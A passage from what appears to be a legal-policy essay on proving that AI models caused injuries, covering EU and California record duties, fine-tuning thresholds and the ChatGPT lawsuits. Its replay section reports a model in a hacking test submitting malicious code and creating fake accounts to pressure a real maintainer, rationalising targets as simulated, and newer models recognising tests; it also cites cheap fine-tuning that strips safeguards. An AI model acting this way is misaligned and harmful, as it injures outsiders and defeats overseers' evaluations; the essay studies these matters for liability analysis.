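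Chips round numbers slightly differently, so the repeated run never matches exactly and the checker has to allow a margin of error, which forgers can exploit. Fang, Jia and colleagues, including several of the method's inventors, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) that someone with a stolen model could, with little compute, forge a training history that passed the checks.

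Spot checks can also miss small changes. If a developer faked 10% of the intervals and the checker repeated 20 at random, the chance of missing every fake would be 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the developer faked only 1%, the chance would be about 82%. Jia and colleagues reduce this problem by checking the intervals in which the weights changed most, but a short fine-tuning run may not be among them.

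*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added statistical checks based on models' tendency to predict text better when they have trained on it recently. Each saved version of a model should do unusually well on the text the developer says it was trained on just before it was saved. Cryptographers have built zero-knowledge proofs of training, which let a developer prove that it ran a stated calculation without revealing the data or weights. In published demonstrations, producing the proof took far more computing than the training, so researchers have mostly used small models.

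These proofs are still research methods rather than routine practice, and most of them need records the developer kept during training. Even a perfect proof would establish only that A's run produced A's weights, not that the run was careful or that nobody changed the weights afterwards.

### Records that European law requires

The AI Act already requires many developers to document their training. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that puts it on the EU market, must keep technical documentation and show it to the authorities on request. Prighter's *Annex XI*, which reproduces the Act's requirements for that documentation, lists the number of training operations, the training time and how the developer obtained its data. The provider must also publish a summary of the training content and explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies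 that build on it.

The injured user could read only the public summary without help. The authorities have to keep trade secrets in the other documents confidential, so the user would probably need a court to order disclosure. Records of older models may also have permanent gaps. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, and the Commission accepts that some information about those models' training data may no longer be available.

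If A releases its weights under a free and open-source licence, it doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the explanation for other companies, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The reasoning, which is partly right, is that open release is already transparent. Investigators can use public weights to test whether one model descends from another, but they can't learn from the weights how A tested the model for dangerous medical advice.

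Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that make it a systemic risk. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of such models. *Article 55*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also requires providers to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

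A's model, at 6.3 × 10^24, falls below the threshold. The guidelines also accept estimates within 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected dozens of models to pass 10^25 within months and described the 2023 figure as outdated. Under the Act, the Commission must update the threshold when necessary, but as of April it hadn't committed to doing so.

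The duties to log a system's use apply to high-risk AI systems, a category that depends on what the system is for. Article 12 requires such systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. These rules are not yet in force. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), amendments published in July postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

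C's chatbot could count as a medical device, so the later date might apply. Even then, Article 12 doesn't expressly require C to record the full answer or the model version. The legal minimum of six months for keeping logs is shorter than the three years German law usually gives an injured person to sue, so a company that keeps them only that long could lawfully delete them before it hears of a claim.

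Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident once it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later study of the causes.

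That restriction would help a claimant, since an expert needs to test the version that gave the wrong dose. But under Article 73, providers of medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If C's chatbot were a medical device, C would have to report the overdose under medical-device law instead, and the ban on altering the system probably wouldn't apply.

The Act also has a research exemption, which matters for incidents involving unreleased models, like the attack on Hugging Face. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their agents' attacks on other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. People familiar with the plans think the incidents could count as a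 failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers such research.

### Records that California requires

California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. Before deploying a new or substantially modified model above this threshold, the developer must publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses, limitations and risk assessments, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains. The California State Assembly's analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, so reports may be hard to compare.

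Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, members of the public can report incidents too, and each report must state whether the incident involved internal use of the model. This disclosure avoids some of the uncertainty in Europe about unreleased models.

The user of the health chatbot would gain little from this law. It focuses on catastrophes, such as a single event that kills more than 50 people, so one wrong dose would not normally count. According to Plural Policy's summary, incident reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

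### When a modifier counts as a provider

The AI Act doesn't specify when a developer that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes responsible for documenting the new version. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original model.

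Ordinary fine-tuning does not change the number of parameters (P) in the formula 6 × P × D, so the comparison depends only on the amount of text (D). A trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, so B would need to train on more than 5 trillion to pass the threshold. B's 200 million tokens are about 0.0013% of A's total.

If B doesn't know how much compute A used and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace A's compute with a fixed number. B's threshold is then a third of 10^25 operations if A's model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. In this example, B's threshold would fall from 2.1 × 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^22 because A kept its records secret, but B's compute would still be about 400 times smaller than the threshold.

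The Commission reasons that a modification this large will probably change the model significantly, and in ways the original developer couldn't have foreseen when it assessed systemic risk. It chose a relative threshold so that people who modify small models wouldn't face a stricter rule than those who modify large ones. B's duties would mostly be limited to its own changes, but it would take on the full duties for systemic risk if A's model was already subject to them.

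The threshold is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. That was an older model, but the result shows that a serious change can take very little compute. A change like this could meet the Commission's general test of a significant change in risk while using far less than a third of the original compute.

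A simple threshold lets the thousands of businesses that adapt models find out whether they have to file documents without commissioning a safety study, which most of them could not afford. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines also allow case-by-case assessment, and B or C may have separate duties as the provider of the finished chatbot.

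There is still a gap in the records, because it's possible that nobody has to document the fine-tuning as a new general-purpose model, even if it removed the safeguard that would have prevented the overdose. B couldn't rely on the one-third threshold as a defence to the user's claim, because the guidelines, by their own terms, don't apply to liability law. The guidelines aren't legally binding even on the meaning of the AI Act, which only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle.

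How B did the fine-tuning may matter more than how much compute it used. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights can help decide whether B or A made the modification. If B uploaded its medical texts to A's service and A's computers did the training, A would have kept the weights and perhaps a copy of the texts. If B downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them itself, A would know nothing about the change.

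### Dividing a loss by compute

A court could try to treat operations as tonnes of carbon dioxide and divide the user's $100,000 loss in proportion to each company's training compute. This has some appeal. Invoices can confirm the figures, and models trained with more compute are usually more capable, so the largest developers would pay most. The result in the running example is:

| Company | Training compute | Share of the loss |
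|---|---|---|
| A | 6.3 × 10^24 | $99,998.67 |
| B | 8.4 × 10^19 | $1.33 |
| C | None | Nothing |

B would pay $1.33 even if the wrong dose came from its own medical texts. C would pay nothing even if it had switched off a filter that would have caught the error.

Training compute has no equivalent of the emission factors Heede used for coal and oil, and equal amounts of compute don't create equal risk. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for how general and capable a model is, and its link to harm is even weaker.

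Harm also depends on how much a model is used. A model may harm nobody if its developer never releases it, while an identical model that is released could answer a billion questions a day. Counting answers would be closer to counting the fuel that customers burn, but it would still treat safe and dangerous answers as equal.

Charging by compute would also create bad incentives. If A used 10% more compute to train its model to refuse dangerous requests, its share of any later loss would rise slightly, while someone who removed those refusals with ten examples would owe almost nothing. A developer could also lower its compute total through distillation, since the guidelines don't count the compute used to train the model that supplies the answers.

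Compute records are better evidence of what A did before the injury. They can support a finding that A trained the model, had enough hardware to do so and controlled the weights at a certain time. They could also help show carelessness, because a company that could pay for 6 × 10^24 operations would struggle to argue that it couldn't afford to test for dangerous doses. They can't show what share of the overdose A caused. A court would need evidence of how the model behaved with and without each company's contribution to determine that.

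### A public register of models

A more useful counterpart to the Carbon Majors database would record models and their ancestry rather than shares of harm. Each entry could give the developer's legal name, the release date, the approximate training compute, a hash of the weights and the models the developer started from. B's entry would point to A's, and C would have to state which entry its chatbot used. Each entry should also list any model whose answers the developer used for distillation.

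The user could then identify A without B's cooperation, even if B had gone bankrupt. Investigators would also have a list of candidates to compare with a fingerprint, and could use the hash to check that a saved copy was the version B had registered. The closest thing in current law is the EU's list of models with systemic risk, but neither A's model nor B's would appear on it.

A register of base models would be small. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 operations, and another 126 that might have been. There are far more models derived from these, since Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models. Requiring an entry for every hobbyist's experiment would cost a lot and make the important entries hard to find. The duty to register could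 begin when a company offers a model to the public or uses it in its business, which would cover C's chatbot and B's sale to C.

Developers would object that rivals could learn about their methods from the entries. That concern is fair for detailed training data and exact compute, but much weaker for the names of the developer and the parent model. The public part could contain only those names, with the rest in a confidential file that a court could order the developer to disclose. Some modifiers would still want to hide the parent model, perhaps because they had broken its licence, and a false entry could send an investigator to the wrong company. Investigators could test suspicious claims about the parent model against the weights.

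Open-weight release is the hardest problem for a register. Someone who alters A's model and shares it under a false name also changes its hash, and a criminal has no reason to register the altered model. Businesses that want customers and insurance have more reason to comply. A register would therefore work best for cases like the health chatbot and worst for the cyberattack, whose victims can't tell which model was involved.

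## Proving that the model caused the injury

Even a complete register would show the user only that C's chatbot ran on B's version of A's model. To apply the but-for test, the lawyers must then decide which hypothetical events the court should compare with what actually happened.

### Choosing the comparison

If the user blames A for skipping a round of medical safety tests, the court could imagine a world with no chatbot. It could instead remove only the alleged defect, by imagining that A ran the tests and corrected its model's error about this medicine. Or it could imagine a safer design that never states a dose and shows the manufacturer's leaflet instead.

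Suppose also that the user had just been reading an online forum that recommended the same excessive dose. B's medical texts contained the error too, so B's fine-tuning might have undone A's correction. Few people who see the leaflet take too much. A court might then estimate:

| What the court imagines | Chance the user would still have overdosed | Chance that the difference caused the illness |
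|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 90% | 10% |
| The same chatbot without the defect | 60% | 40% |
| A chatbot that shows the leaflet | 10% | 90% |

Only the leaflet design gets the user past 50%.

The type of claim limits the choice of comparison. In a negligence claim, the court replaces the careless step with a careful one and changes nothing else, so the claim against A would fail at 40%. A design-defect claim against C would use the leaflet design, and could succeed if the user also proved that this design was a reasonable alternative. C would reply that people use its chatbot because they have lost the leaflet or can't understand it. The no-chatbot comparison suits a claim that the company shouldn't have offered the product to this person at all, for example because the user was a child.

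Developers may still prefer the comparison with no chatbot at all, because it gives them credit for preventing overdoses. That is a weak defense against one injured person's claim, since a surgeon who saves most patients is still liable for a careless operation. But developers can fairly object if a court compares every bad answer with a perfect chatbot's, because they would then pay for mistakes that no available design could have avoided.

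The early lawsuits against OpenAI raise the same problem. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) summarises complaints that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too eager to agree with users. If the early release was the wrongful act, the court should consider what would have happened if OpenAI had released the model later. In the meantime, the same people might have confided in an older OpenAI model or a rival's chatbot, and the claimants would need evidence that those chatbots would have answered differently.

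### Evidence from large numbers of users

Investigators can estimate what would have happened without the defect by comparing large groups of users. Suppose 3 in every 10,000 people who use the defective version fall ill from an overdose, against 1 in 10,000 who use a version without the defect. Two thirds of the cases among users of the defective version are then extra. Epidemiologists call this share the attributable fraction, and calculate it in the same way as the fraction of attributable risk for heatwaves. It meets the 50% standard if nothing else distinguishes this user from the others who fell ill.

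If the rates were 1.5 and 1 per 10,000, the attributable fraction would be one third and the claim would fail. In general:

attributable fraction = 1 − 1/RR

The relative risk (RR) is the rate of injury with the defect divided by the rate without it. The fraction of injuries attributable to the defect passes 50% when RR is above 2, so many American courts look for evidence that a product more than doubled the risk. A federal appeals court applied this rule in 1995, when the *Daubert* case returned to it from the Supreme Court. The families blamed a morning-sickness drug, Bendectin, for their children's limb defects, and lost because their experts couldn't show that it had more than doubled the risk. The Texas Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), but warned that a relative risk above 2 wasn't a litmus test.

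The rule fits the standard of proof, but what a company owes can change abruptly around a doubling of the risk. A company that multiplies the risk by 1.9 causes about 47% of the injuries among its users but could pay for none of them. One that multiplies it by 2.1 could pay for all of its users' injuries, although about 48% would have happened anyway.

AI companies could collect this evidence more easily than drug makers can. C could give each version of the chatbot to randomly chosen users, as internet companies often do to test new features. However, serious injuries are rare. With 100,000 users on each version, the rates of 3 and 1 per 10,000 would produce about 30 and 10 illnesses. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk would run from about 1.5 to 6.1, so a doubling of the risk would be likely but far from certain. C also sees conversations rather than hospital records, and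 it can't ethically keep offering a version it knows is dangerous.

Researchers could count dangerous answers instead of injuries, since the answers are far more common. They would then need separate evidence of how many people follow such answers and fall ill.

### Why the fraction can differ from the probability of causation

In the late 1980s, the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins showed that the attributable fraction doesn't always equal the probability that the exposure caused a given person's illness. The fraction includes only extra cases, but an exposure can also hasten illness in people who would have fallen ill anyway.

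Suppose 100 patients have a disease that would destroy their kidneys within 20 years. A chatbot's bad advice makes each patient's kidneys fail five years sooner. A study that counts kidney failures over the full 20 years finds 100 with the advice and 100 without it. The relative risk is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero, even though the advice harmed every patient.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a definition that is closer to the legal question. The probability of necessity (PN) applies to someone who received the defective product and fell ill:

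PN = Pr(the person would have stayed well without the defect | defect present, person ill)

This is the but-for test written as a probability. It equals the attributable fraction if the defect never protects anyone from illness and the groups are comparable, so that the difference in illness comes from the defect and not from differences between the users.

Either assumption can fail. If C sold the defective version mainly to care homes, its users would be older and frailer, and that alone might have tripled the illness rate. The fraction would then be too high.

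The attributable fraction can also be lower than the probability of causation. For example, a defect that makes the chatbot round every dose up would cause some users to overdose but spare others the illness they would have suffered from too small a dose. If 100 in a million users would fall ill without the defect and 150 with it, the attributable fraction is one third. But if the defect prevented 50 of the original 100 illnesses and caused 100 new ones, then 100 of the 150 people who fell ill would have stayed well without it, so the probability of causation is two thirds.

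Pearl and Jin Tian proved in 2000 that when the groups are comparable, the attributable fraction is the lowest value PN can take. A relative risk of 3 therefore supports the user's claim, but a relative risk of 1.5 doesn't show that the defect probably did no harm, because PN could be anywhere from one third to 1. Since the user carries the burden of proof, a claim based on a relative risk of 1.5 still fails without other evidence.

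There will usually be some evidence of what happened in the particular case. For example, a saved conversation, a half-empty packet and a blood test can show that a user took exactly the dose the model gave. Such evidence can matter far more than the average risk. Courts need the average risk most in chemical and drug cases, because nobody can see which molecule caused a disease.

### Running the model again

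Investigators can also run the same model many times from the same point, changing one factor each time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, did this after one of its tests went wrong.

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

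The model had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, so AISI wanted to know whether the model would have stopped given clear evidence that the maintainer was a real person.

When the record of a long AI task grows too long for the model to process, the software replaces it with a summary and the model continues from there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) made such a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "persona". They then added clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses to its commands. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to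 16.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. With about four, it usually said, when asked separately, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but it still attacked. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 replays.

The replays are good evidence that missing information about the maintainer was not a but-for cause of the attack, because supplying the information changed nothing. An explicit ban usually made a difference, but that doesn't prove AISI was careless to leave one out, since a court might reasonably expect a model not to attack strangers even without a ban.

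The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every replay ended in something that could have injured anyone. With only 25 runs, a result of 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate as low as 86%, and a result of 3 out of 25 is compatible with anything from about 3% to 31%.

The researchers also changed the model. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never continued the attack from the same summary, which a claimant could offer as evidence that a safer design was possible. To see whether the behaviour was specific to this incident, the researchers then tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

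| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

If Mythos 5.1 is the safer alternative, the relative risk is 200 and the attributable fraction is 99.5%. But the newer Anthropic models also raised the possibility much more often that they were being tested for misbehaviour. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. A lawyer who treated 0.3% as the rate in ordinary use would be assuming that recognising the test had no effect on it.

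Other figures in the table also have problems. Opus 4.8 ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate could be too low. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its output stated that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so the model might act differently on the real internet.

### A model's explanation of its own conduct

The AISI results give an expert a strong reason to run the replays rather than rely on the model's answers about why it acted or what it would have done with better information. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where their answers to a direct question indicated that attacking would harm real people.

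The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would suffer harm, the mismatch was clear in only three models. Two honest experts could therefore interview the same model and reach different conclusions.

Mythos 5's explanations also leaned toward the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for this conclusion. The most common was that the software project contained a file of instructions for Claude, which many human programmers also keep. Another was the circular argument that the exercise must have a solution, so the designers must have created the maintainer as part of it. The researchers found no similarly bad arguments that the maintainer was real, a conclusion that would have required the model to stop.

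The researchers suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish a task. If so, a claimant could point to a careless step in training rather than just a bad outcome. The researchers call their evidence relatively indirect because they had no access to details of Anthropic's training. A claimant would need a court order to get those details.

### What a replay can miss

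A replay needs the model that caused the harm, and developers retire models quickly. OpenAI has released several generations since GPT-4o, so testing today's ChatGPT would reveal little about what happened to someone who used it in 2025. If the company still has the old weights, a court can order it to let an expert test them. Open-weight models are easier to test later, because anyone who saved a copy can still run it.

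Randomness creates a more difficult problem. Most chatbots pick each word partly by chance, so the same question can produce a safe answer once and a dangerous one the next time. Suppose investigators replay the user's conversation 1,000 times and the chatbot gives the dangerous dose in 400 of them. After they correct A's error, it does so in 300. There are two reasonable ways to turn these results into a probability of causation:

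- **The same luck carries over.** If the correction only ever removes dangerous answers, 300 of the 400 would still have happened. The probability that the error caused this one is 100/400, or 25%.
- **The chatbot draws again.** In the imagined world, it has a 30% chance of giving a dangerous answer, whatever happened in reality. The probability that the user would have received a safe one is 70%.

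The user loses under the first calculation and wins under the second. Engineers can partly test the first by reusing the same random numbers, but the but-for test does not determine which calculation a court should use. The choice matters little when the effect is large. If correcting the error cut the dangerous answers from 400 to 10, the two results would be 97.5% and 99%.

Missing context can also make a replay unreliable. C's standing instructions, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and any web pages it looked up could all have affected the answer. Even with the complete transcript, AISI had to invent what would have happened after the point where the replay began.

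Investigators can't rerun the human side of a conversation. If the chatbot's first answer changes, the user might reply differently, and after ten exchanges the investigators are studying a conversation that never took place. This is a serious problem when someone talked to a chatbot every day for months, as many of the people suing OpenAI describe, but it hardly matters for a single question about a dose.

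### The ChatGPT injury cases

Everything that follows about what ChatGPT did to these users is an allegation unless it is described as a ruling.

The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that over several months ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family, and they rely heavily on his saved conversations. These transcripts can show what the chatbot wrote, but they are much weaker evidence of what Adam would have done if it had written something else.

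In February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate 12 lawsuits and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The proceeding is number 5431, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* quotes the request, which described eight of the cases. Five of those, including Raine, concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

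Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that the cases concern GPT-4o and share questions of law and fact. One is whether the model's design can push vulnerable people towards delusion or suicide, which is a question of general causation. Evidence on this could serve every claimant, but each would still have to prove specific causation from their own history.

The allegations also require different kinds of proof. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. OpenAI can answer a claim about self-harm instructions by showing that the person would easily have found them elsewhere. That answer works less well against a claim that ChatGPT encouraged someone, because a person reading a web page gets no reply to their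 doubts.

In newer complaints, claimants try to rule out other causes. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents several claimants, describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT for three months. The group alleges that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If a court accepts this, OpenAI loses its most obvious alternative explanation. But the police didn't find that ChatGPT was the cause, and families don't always know what a relative who died by suicide was going through.

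In two October 2026 claims from the same group, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of conversations with ChatGPT caused psychosis. Both survived, so they can testify about what they believed and why, and doctors can examine them. Like the Habib case, these claims will probably join the coordinated proceeding.

Two other lawsuits are much closer to the health-chatbot example. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. If the conversation survives, the lawyers can compare the schedule with what she took, and a neurologist can say whether reducing the dose that quickly was likely to kill her. OpenAI could still ask whether she had already decided to stop taking the medicine, or was following someone else's advice.

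According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice made him delay seeking care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. He must prove both that he would have gone to a doctor sooner without the advice and that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the embolism or made it less serious.

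### How OpenAI answers

In its November 2025 answer to the Raine complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and blamed his misuse of the chatbot. The company said he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that number is right, it helps OpenAI show it took some care, but it doesn't show that the other messages were harmless. The family can also argue that a chatbot that has told a user to seek help 100 times should have ended the conversation.

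Misuse is a stronger defence when nobody could have foreseen it. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the state attorneys general suing OpenAI argue that some safeguards are easy to get around, and that whistleblowers have indicated the company should know about the dangers. If the states prove this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable.

OpenAI's point about Adam's earlier mental illness could mean that he would have died even without ChatGPT, in which case the but-for test fails. It could also mean that he was unusually vulnerable, which is generally no defence. American and English law have long held that defendants must take their victims as they find them, so a careless driver pays for a frail passenger's broken hip even if a healthy passenger would have been unhurt.

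*Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a case in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. Because mania is part of bipolar disorder, his lawyers will need to show that the chatbot made this episode worse or changed how it ended. They could use his medical records to compare it with earlier episodes.

### What courts and states have done

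By early December 2026, no court was reported to have decided whether ChatGPT had caused any of these deaths or injuries. The coordination order only arranges how the California cases will proceed.

Other rulings have been just as limited. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a claim by Soelberg's estate. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that the dispute was about whether the claim could continue alongside a separate one in state court, and the judge didn't rule on causation.

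A court can secure evidence quickly. After a woman told a San Francisco judge that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her, the judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers copies of his conversations within days and to keep his account locked until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The order was a temporary measure to protect her, and the judge did not find that ChatGPT had harmed her.

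The eight state lawsuits of October 2026 largely avoid the problem of specific causation, because they are mainly about OpenAI's safety claims. A state can usually win this kind of case by proving that a company's statements were likely to mislead people, without proving that the product injured anyone in particular. The injuries the lawsuits describe, including those from dangerous medical advice, serve as examples. Florida had brought a similar case in June. Texas has also sued, under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

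A win for the states would therefore help an injured user only indirectly. It could make internal documents public and show that OpenAI knew of a danger, but the user would still need evidence that the danger caused their injury.

### When someone else acts in between

Even if an injury wouldn't have happened without the chatbot, a later act by someone else can end the developer's responsibility. Lawyers call such an act an intervening or superseding cause. The outcome usually depends mainly on whether the developer should have foreseen that kind of act.

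The user's decision to take the dose shown on the screen would not release C from liability, because C's product invited the user to take it. If a nurse instead read the answer, recognised the dose as dangerous and gave it anyway to hurt the patient, C's chatbot would still have contributed to the injury, but few courts would hold C liable for the nurse's crime.

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause too, because they saw it as the person's deliberate choice. They made exceptions when the defendant had caused a mental state that destroyed the person's self-control, or had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a prison or hospital might. This explains why the claimants stress delusion and dependence on the chatbot. English law is sometimes more favourable to the family. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), the House of Lords held an employer liable for the suicide of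 a worker who had become severely depressed after an accident at its factory.

Crimes against other people raise the question of what the developer could have known. OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. If the court decides that OpenAI had such a duty, the claimant will also need evidence that somebody would have acted on the warning in time.

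The defence is weaker when the company's carelessness lay in failing to guard against crime. A landlord who ignores a broken front door after several burglaries can't put all the blame on the next burglar. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT gave a woman in North Carolina a "personalized plan" for killing her husband. If the conversation proves this, OpenAI could hardly argue that the chatbot was given no warning of the crime. The maker of an open-weight model, however, sees none of the criminal's requests, so a claimant would have to show that the danger was foreseeable before release.

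The actions of the company or organisation running the model can also be an intervening cause. In the AISI incident, the institute had switched on internet access and the safeguards were off. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying of this and similar incidents that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". If a monitor would have stopped the attack in time, the lack of one was a but-for cause alongside the model's behaviour. Anthropic could blame AISI's choices, but a developer that supplies a model for hacking tests can foresee that some tests will be badly contained.

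## When the responsible developer cannot be singled out

Replaying a model can show what it would have done differently, but the claimant first has to know which model to replay. Suppose one of five developers must have caused an injury, and each is equally likely to have done so. The chance for each is 20%, so the claimant loses against all five under the ordinary standard of proof. Courts have made exceptions in a few similar cases, involving hunters, a pregnancy drug and industrial dust.

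Three invented AI cases show how far those exceptions might reach:

- A fraudster sends a retired teacher a letter that appears to come from her bank, and she loses $100,000. Any of three models, X, Y and Z, could have written it.
- Thousands of people have altered company A's open-weight model. A website that has since closed used one of the altered copies, which gave a patient a dangerous dose.
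- Thousands of accounts use several models to spread a false rumour that a town's tap water is poisonous. The town spends $1 million on bottled water and a helpline.

### Two careless hunters

The Supreme Court of California's *Summers v. Tice* (1948) arose from a quail hunt. Charles Summers was in plain view of his two companions when they both fired at a bird in his direction from 75 yards away. One pellet hit him in the eye and another in the lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, but nobody could tell which man had fired that pellet.

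The two hunters were equally likely to have fired the shot, so the probability for each was 50%, just short of the standard of proof. The court therefore shifted the burden, requiring each hunter to prove that he hadn't fired it. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole loss. The court reasoned that both had been careless towards Summers, and that if one could escape liability because of the doubt, so could the other. It left the hunters to divide the damages between themselves.

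The rule applies only if every defendant acted wrongfully and, normally, only if every possible culprit is before the court. German law has a similar rule, which makes all participants in a dangerous activity liable when one of them caused the damage but nobody can discover which one.

An AI case could meet these conditions. Suppose C sent half its users' questions to B's medical model and half to a rival's. Suppose also that B and the rival had both carelessly left the same wrong dose in their models, and that C kept no record of which model answered the injured user. B and the rival would be in the same position as the hunters, and the user could recover the full $100,000 from either.

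The teacher's case is much weaker than Summers's. Both hunters fired towards Summers, but at most one of the three developers' models was involved in her letter. The fraudster may have used a fourth model, or none. Identifying the model might not be enough either, because her loss is purely financial and developers owe a narrower duty to prevent that kind of loss.

The patient can't use the rule either, because thousands of people altered A's model. Many of them are anonymous, and most probably weren't careless. The town has a different problem, since several models contributed to the rumour and it can't be traced to just one of them.

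### Dividing the loss by sales

Until 1971, drug companies sold a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case decided by the Supreme Court of California, Judith Sindell alleged that DES caused cancer in the daughters of women who took it, and that the cancer took at least 10 or 12 years to appear. She had needed surgery for a malignant tumour, but she couldn't find out which of about 200 companies had made her mother's pills.

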